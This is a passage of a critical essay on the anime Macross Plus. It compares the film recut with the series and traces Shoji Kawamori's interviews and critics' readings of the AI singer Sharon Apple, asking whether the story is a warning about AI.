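The film's largest addition is to Guld's last battle, against the unmanned Ghost. Gundam Anime Blog recalls that the series showed only snippets of distant planes, while the film shows the whole fight. Guld seems to be finished and drops away, then climbs back up and switches off the YF-21's safety limiters. He chases the Ghost until the two aircraft look like shooting stars. The acceleration crushes his organs and drags back his skin, and he hits the Ghost just as his eyes burst. In Fandom's description, his head explodes inside his helmet and he then drifts into orbit. Akemi's Anime World's *Macross Plus: The Movie*, which includes a guide for parents, confirms that the film has one fairly bloody scene that the series lacks.

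Opus and Silver Emulsion both prefer Guld's death in the movie to the abrupt one in the series, although Silver Emulsion finds it somewhat melodramatic. The Anime Cafe's 1990s review, *Macross Plus The Movie*, praises the inclusion of more of Guld but criticizes the scene as overdone.

The scene is hard to watch, and it supports the military's case for the Ghost better than anything in the series does. With the limiters off, Guld's aircraft holds together long enough to catch the Ghost, but his body gives out first. Perhaps he can keep steering as long as he does only because the YF-21 responds to thought, and a pilot who needed his hands would have lost control sooner. If so, the human victory depends on a man joined to a machine, and he dies to match the Ghost for a few seconds, whereas an unmanned fighter could have rammed its target without killing anybody.

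The scene shows what Guld is willing to give up for his friends, while the Ghost has nothing to lose. Viewers may admire him more than they do in the series. His willingness to sacrifice himself is a reason to value him, but it is hardly a reason to have him fly the fighter.

### Myung sings again

The Movie Edition makes two additions about Myung's own voice, one before Sharon takes over and one at the end. In the first, Myung talks about Eden with a character called Raymond and dodges a question about whether she might sing instead of Sharon. The question is awkward for her because she secretly plays a part in Sharon's act.

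The second change is the new ending. The series ends with Myung waving to Isamu at sunrise. In the film, he lands and they meet on top of the fortress, where he tells her that her singing helped him win. She starts to sing "Voices", and a memory shows them as children, trying to catch a giant pterosaur feather with Guld's help. Then Myung and Isamu raise their hands like aircraft and point them at a star that stands for Guld.

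In both versions Myung sings in an emergency to break Sharon's hold on Isamu. The series leaves open whether she will sing again, but the film also shows her singing when nothing depends on it, without a crowd or a computer reading her brainwaves. The scene resolves the question she had dodged with Raymond and is the film's clearest contrast between her and Sharon, who always performs to affect her listeners.

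Akemi's Anime World and Bicknell both prefer this ending, and Bicknell thinks the whole recut serves Myung especially well. He singles out her escape through the fortress, which the film intercuts with Isamu's dogfight outside. Silver Emulsion disagrees, saying that the shorter running time leaves too little room for Myung and that the new dialogue weakens the ending by explaining what was already obvious. Isamu's remark about Myung's singing sounds like one of those lines.

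Lynzee Loveridge, who saw the film in 2024 at a New York screening that Kawamori attended, makes a more serious objection in her Anime News Network column *The Anime Backlog*. She argues that the story ends by repairing the two men's friendship and fails to centre Myung, "the actual victim of the whole conflict". The new scenes support her argument more than Bicknell's. Kawamori gave Myung back her singing, but he also added more flashbacks to Guld's assault on her. Neither fan list records a scene in which she speaks about the assault, and her last gesture in the film is a salute to Guld.

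## What Kawamori and critics say the AI story is about

Only one of Kawamori's interviews about Sharon Apple, in the companion book of October 1995, dates from the time of the production. The others date from 2016 to 2026. He gave most of these later interviews through interpreters, to people who wanted to know whether he had foreseen the present.

### What he said in 1995

The interviewer asked Kawamori whether he intended a link between the world of Macross and the real one, which the storyboards seemed to hint at. In Zimmerit's translation, he pointed to the state of the world after the Cold War, around the time of the Gulf War, and to the development of computers and virtual reality. He added that science fiction had often used this kind of setting, but that interest in it within the genre was fading. He may have had the Ghost X-9 in mind when he mentioned the Gulf War, and Sharon when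 he mentioned virtual reality, but this is a guess based on a very short answer.

When an interviewer asked whether a virtual idol was realistic, Kawamori said yes. He had no intention of presenting Sharon as a novelty and drew her as something that already existed. He compared her to his own work, asking "how do we empathize with these pictures at all?" The interviewer suggested that Sharon might be a way of approaching religious faith, since believers also love something without a body. Kawamori agreed at once. He said that a drawing is still a drawing however good the voice actor is, and that readers feel a great deal for manga even though it has no voices. He called this a human mystery, and not in a bad way.

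Neither man mentions artificial intelligence. They discuss Sharon as an image that people love, and Kawamori is puzzled by the people who love her. This description fits the concert on Eden, where a crowd adores a singer who is partly a fraud, much better than it fits the ending, where she acts on her own.

### What he remembered later

In July 2016 Kawamori gave a different account. According to T-ONO's *Shoji Kawamori Interview @ Anime Expo 2016*, he created Sharon because artificial intelligence was evolving rapidly at the time, not because of any "virtual diva(s) concept". The questions explain some of the difference, since the 1995 interviewer had brought up virtual idols, while in 2016 he was asked whether he followed trends in pop music. He was also thinking about AI that summer. Discussing a new series he was planning, he told Zac Bertschy of Anime News Network that AI was "almost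 like replacing human beings" and made him wonder what humans could really do. He may well have had AI in mind in 1994, but the claim that it mattered more than the idol relies on his memory more than twenty years later.

He also told T-ONO that he had deliberately put the shift from piloted aircraft to drones into Macross Plus. The story never settles whether fighters need pilots. For *Macross Delta* (2016), the television series he was then making, he assumed that a pilot can no longer beat a drone, and he had a group of singers sharpen the pilots' abilities.

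Kawamori told Liu (2018), in *Macross Creator Shoji Kawamori*, that when he was making Macross Plus it was "pretty obvious" that AI would soon enter people's lives. He was surprised that it had not stayed with the military. Asked later why he so often sets stories in China, he described travelling alone in about 1985 through Chinese villages that had no electricity or television. The children there were lively and cheerful, which shocked him because he loved technology and made television for a living. He said this dilemma went into shows such as Macross Plus, which deal with mind control and new technology.

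The link is loose, and little on screen reflects it except perhaps the home-made glider the three friends play with as children. But it suggests that Kawamori had doubts about entertainment, including his own, years before he invented Sharon.

### Hatsune Miku and the VTubers

In 2019 Osmond asked Kawamori what he thought of Hatsune Miku, singing software represented by a cartoon girl. Wataru Sasaki of Crypton Future Media created her, according to the Japan Foundation's *What does Hatsune Miku embody?* (2018). Since her release in 2007, users have written huge numbers of songs for her and put them online. She also "performs" at concerts, and an annual event devoted to her drew 30,000 visitors in 2017.

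Kawamori told Osmond that his staff had called the idea of fans going crazy over Sharon impossible, and that Miku's arrival let him say "I told you so!" He felt awkward about Miku at first, but thought her makers were improving her. He told the story again in 2024. In May 2026 he told Treese, in *Macross Creator Shoji Kawamori Talks New Movie Labyrinth, Surprising Anime Fans*, that the staff had laughed in his face when he showed them the storyboard. All three accounts come from Kawamori himself and make the same point, though the staff's reaction has become harsher in the retelling.

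Osmond writes that Macross Plus predicted Miku "with unnerving accuracy". It was accurate about what happens on stage, but less so about what happens backstage. Kawamori was struck that both singers have a person "inside", since Miku's voice comes from samples of the voice actor Saki Fujita. But Fujita recorded her sounds in advance and Miku's users decide what she sings, whereas Myung supplies Sharon's feeling live and in secret, for an act that other people own. Unlike Sharon, Miku has no will of her own that could turn against anyone.

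VTubers are a closer match. They are performers who stream online as animated characters, usually with software that copies their movements. In Anime Corner's *Shoji Kawamori on Macross and More* (2024), Kawamori said that VTubers do very similar things to Sharon, but that he did not know whether she had influenced them. A VTuber's character shows the reactions of a performer who is out of sight. Myung does roughly the same job for Sharon before the chip, although Sharon's management denies that there is a performer.

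### What he failed to foresee

At the same 2024 round table, Kawamori admitted that he had never expected AI to develop so quickly. According to Comics Beat, he said that people then thought AI would replace humans only in simple tasks, and that he had not predicted it would do so in creative fields.

This remark fits the plot, though it is strange coming from the man who invented a machine pop star. Before Marge installs the chip, Sharon cannot do the creative part of her job without Myung.

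His 2024 account is harder to reconcile with what he said in 2018. "Pretty obvious" and "never thought AI would develop so quickly" may both be true, since he could have expected the development but misjudged when it would come. But in 2018 he also said he was surprised to see AI outside the military, although Sharon, his own best-known AI, works in show business. Programs that write and draw on request arrived between the two interviews and probably changed what he thought there was to foresee. The 2024 account is more trustworthy on the creative fields, because he was turning down credit that his interviewers would happily have given him.

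### His views on real AI

Kawamori's remarks about real AI have mostly been about what people should keep doing for themselves. In an interview with the scholar Hirabayashi, *河森正治氏インタビュー* ("Interview with Shōji Kawamori", 2021), he described learning a Native American way of tracking animals, which its teachers pass on only through experience. He feared that without such teaching, people in the age of AI might be unable to preserve their humanity and the value of living.

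In 2023 Kawamori was less sure of the future than he had been when he made *Macross Plus*. In a conversation that year, which Ani-Gamers published about three years later as *Shoji Kawamori and Hidetaka Tenjin Talk Macross in the US*, he said that the previous two or three years had brought extreme change and that he did not know what tomorrow's world would be like. He thought education would have to change, and that people now had to ask what they could do that AI could not. *From Macross to Scooters* (Dong, 2024) reported that in July 2024 he worried AI would make it harder to persuade anyone to learn to draw in 2D. Later that year he told the round table that AI's answers were becoming more human but "lack emotion", as Sharon does before the chip. He may have changed his views since then.

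Kawamori's newest interviews promote *Labyrinth*, a film that opened in Japan on January 1, 2026, and focus on smartphones and social media. In the film, a timid girl named Shiori gets stuck inside her phone while a bolder online double takes over her life. Anime Trending's *To Macross' Shoji Kawamori, The Smartphone Is as Awe-inspiring as a Giant Mech* (2025) describes another character, a technology entrepreneur who wants to connect human minds to smartphones. In *Crafting a Film About Social Media-Induced Trauma*, Kawamori told Eisenbeis that the double doesn't know what she wants because she doesn't care what anyone thinks of her and can do whatever she likes.

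Kawamori has returned to a woman's uninhibited double and a link between mind and machine, but this time AI is not the subject. Sharon has the opposite problem to the new double, because she knows exactly what she wants.

### The industry, or Myung?

Critics have mostly treated Sharon as a symbol. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction considers her "less a conventional malevolent AI" than a symbol of the entertainment industry's power to take over people's inner lives. Her concerts bypass the audience's judgment, and once she is conscious she embodies a monstrous version of the one-sided bond between a star and her fans. The entry also compares her to a vampire, because she lives on Myung's feelings and leaves Myung empty and voiceless.

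This reading fits the concert on Eden very well, since a business there sells a woman's emotions under another name. It fits the takeover less well, because no executive orders it and Sharon uses the crowd mainly to get at one man. The same entry attributes the takeover to her "megalomania", which sounds much like a conventional malevolent AI. The industry also has nothing to do with the Ghost, which the military develops for its own reasons. Sharon did not take Myung's voice, either. Myung had already given up singing, which Opus plausibly blames on Guld's assault and the loss of her friends.

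Osmond reads Sharon more personally, as the "almost literal embodiment of Myung's lost dreams". His best evidence is the scene at the dark window, which ends when Myung slides to the floor and reveals Sharon behind her in the glass. He compares it to *Perfect Blue*, Satoshi Kon's later animated film about a former pop singer and her phantom double.

Myung's lost dreams explain why she is miserable, since Sharon has the career she gave up, but they don't explain Sharon's actions once she is free. By then Sharon is already the most famous singer in the galaxy, and she wants Isamu. Opus comes closer by saying that Sharon expresses the conflicting emotions Myung has repressed for years. The plot supports this almost point by point, although Opus also says that Sharon falls in love with Guld, and her scheme in the last part is for Isamu.

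### A song that does harm

Both Osmond and Opus see the story as a reversal of the first Macross and its healing song. Kawamori told Hirabayashi that he ended the war in that series with a song because winning it with a powerful weapon or a hero's special strength would have meant force beating force, which he found too obvious. He also wanted music to do more than raise fighting spirit, as armies had long used it to do. Since the aliens had no culture, he wondered what would happen if a song stopped them.

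Macross Plus only half reverses that idea. Sharon's singing makes people helpless, but Myung's singing frees Isamu. In the end, force still destroys the machines, through an attack and a crash, and Myung's song mostly makes that possible.

Kawamori may have made the idol the danger to avoid repeating himself, rather than out of a fear of technology. According to Dong, he told fans in 2024 that viewers now expect a song to be the key to any Macross story, so he has to find something new. He was already anxious not to repeat himself in the 1990s, and reversing the idol's role was an obvious way to do something different.

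### Is Sharon a weak villain?

Opus praises the music and animation but calls the story of Sharon's awakening "pretty goofy and underwhelming". It says that Sharon never works as the main villain, and that the scene where she captures Myung and explains her plans has far less drama than it should.

The complaint is fair about the scale of the plot but less fair about the motive. Sharon's plan to give Isamu a fatal thrill makes a warped kind of sense, but it is much less clear why she needs to hypnotise a whole city to do it. Perhaps she can't help it, because her makers built her to captivate crowds, but the story leaves viewers to work that out. It also relies on a single chip to turn an unfinished stage act into a conscious being, with very little explanation of how a machine comes to have a will.

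### Three films in Tokyo

The Movie Edition screened at the Tokyo festival in November 1995 alongside Mamoru Oshii's *Ghost in the Shell*, in which a policewoman with an artificial body hunts a hacker that turns out to be a program that has become conscious. Opus suspects that Kawamori's team was aiming for the same sort of thinking about AI, and points to a short philosophical discussion in *Macross Plus* that refers to Aristotle. The team cannot have been copying Oshii's film, because the video series was complete months before the film opened, but the comic that the film adapts had been out for years.

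If they were aiming for that, they did not get very far. Oshii's program argues that it is a living thing and asks for political asylum, but Sharon never asks anyone to recognise her as a person, and no other character wonders whether destroying her is a kind of killing.

"Magnetic Rose", one of the three stories in the anthology *Memories*, is much closer to Macross Plus. As Osmond describes it, an artificial singer takes over a real person's love and turns it into something lethal, which is also what Sharon does. Yoko Kanno wrote the music for both, and Kōji Morimoto, who designed Sharon's concerts, directed "Magnetic Rose" from a script by Satoshi Kon. But the singer in "Magnetic Rose" is long dead and only her machines still run, while Myung is alive and can sing back to Sharon.

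### Whether it is a warning about AI

Kawamori does not call Macross Plus a warning in any of these interviews. In 1995 he sounded more like an enthusiast. He complained that film-makers had done everything fundamental in cinema's first thirty years, and said he wanted to work on an entirely new medium. "Like Sharon," the interviewer suggested, and Kawamori replied, "Exactly."

The plot is more cautionary than Kawamori was. Someone breaks the law to give a machine a will, and the military connects the Ghost, an armed, pilotless aircraft, to a network that the machine can take over. Viewers can reasonably see this as a warning, and Kawamori's 2018 remark about mind control gives them some support. But the danger comes from who is giving the Ghost its orders, since it follows them and does not rebel.

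Kawamori came closest to stating a moral in May 2026, while discussing phones. He told Nguyen, in *Shoji Kawamori on Smartphones, Giant Robots, and the Hidden Power*, that technology is "very alluring" and that most people don't realise this is part of the danger. The remark fits Sharon well. Read this way, Macross Plus is a cautionary story about machines that work on people's feelings, which is narrower than a warning about AI in general. This reading also leaves room for the question he asked in 1995 about why people fall for a picture.
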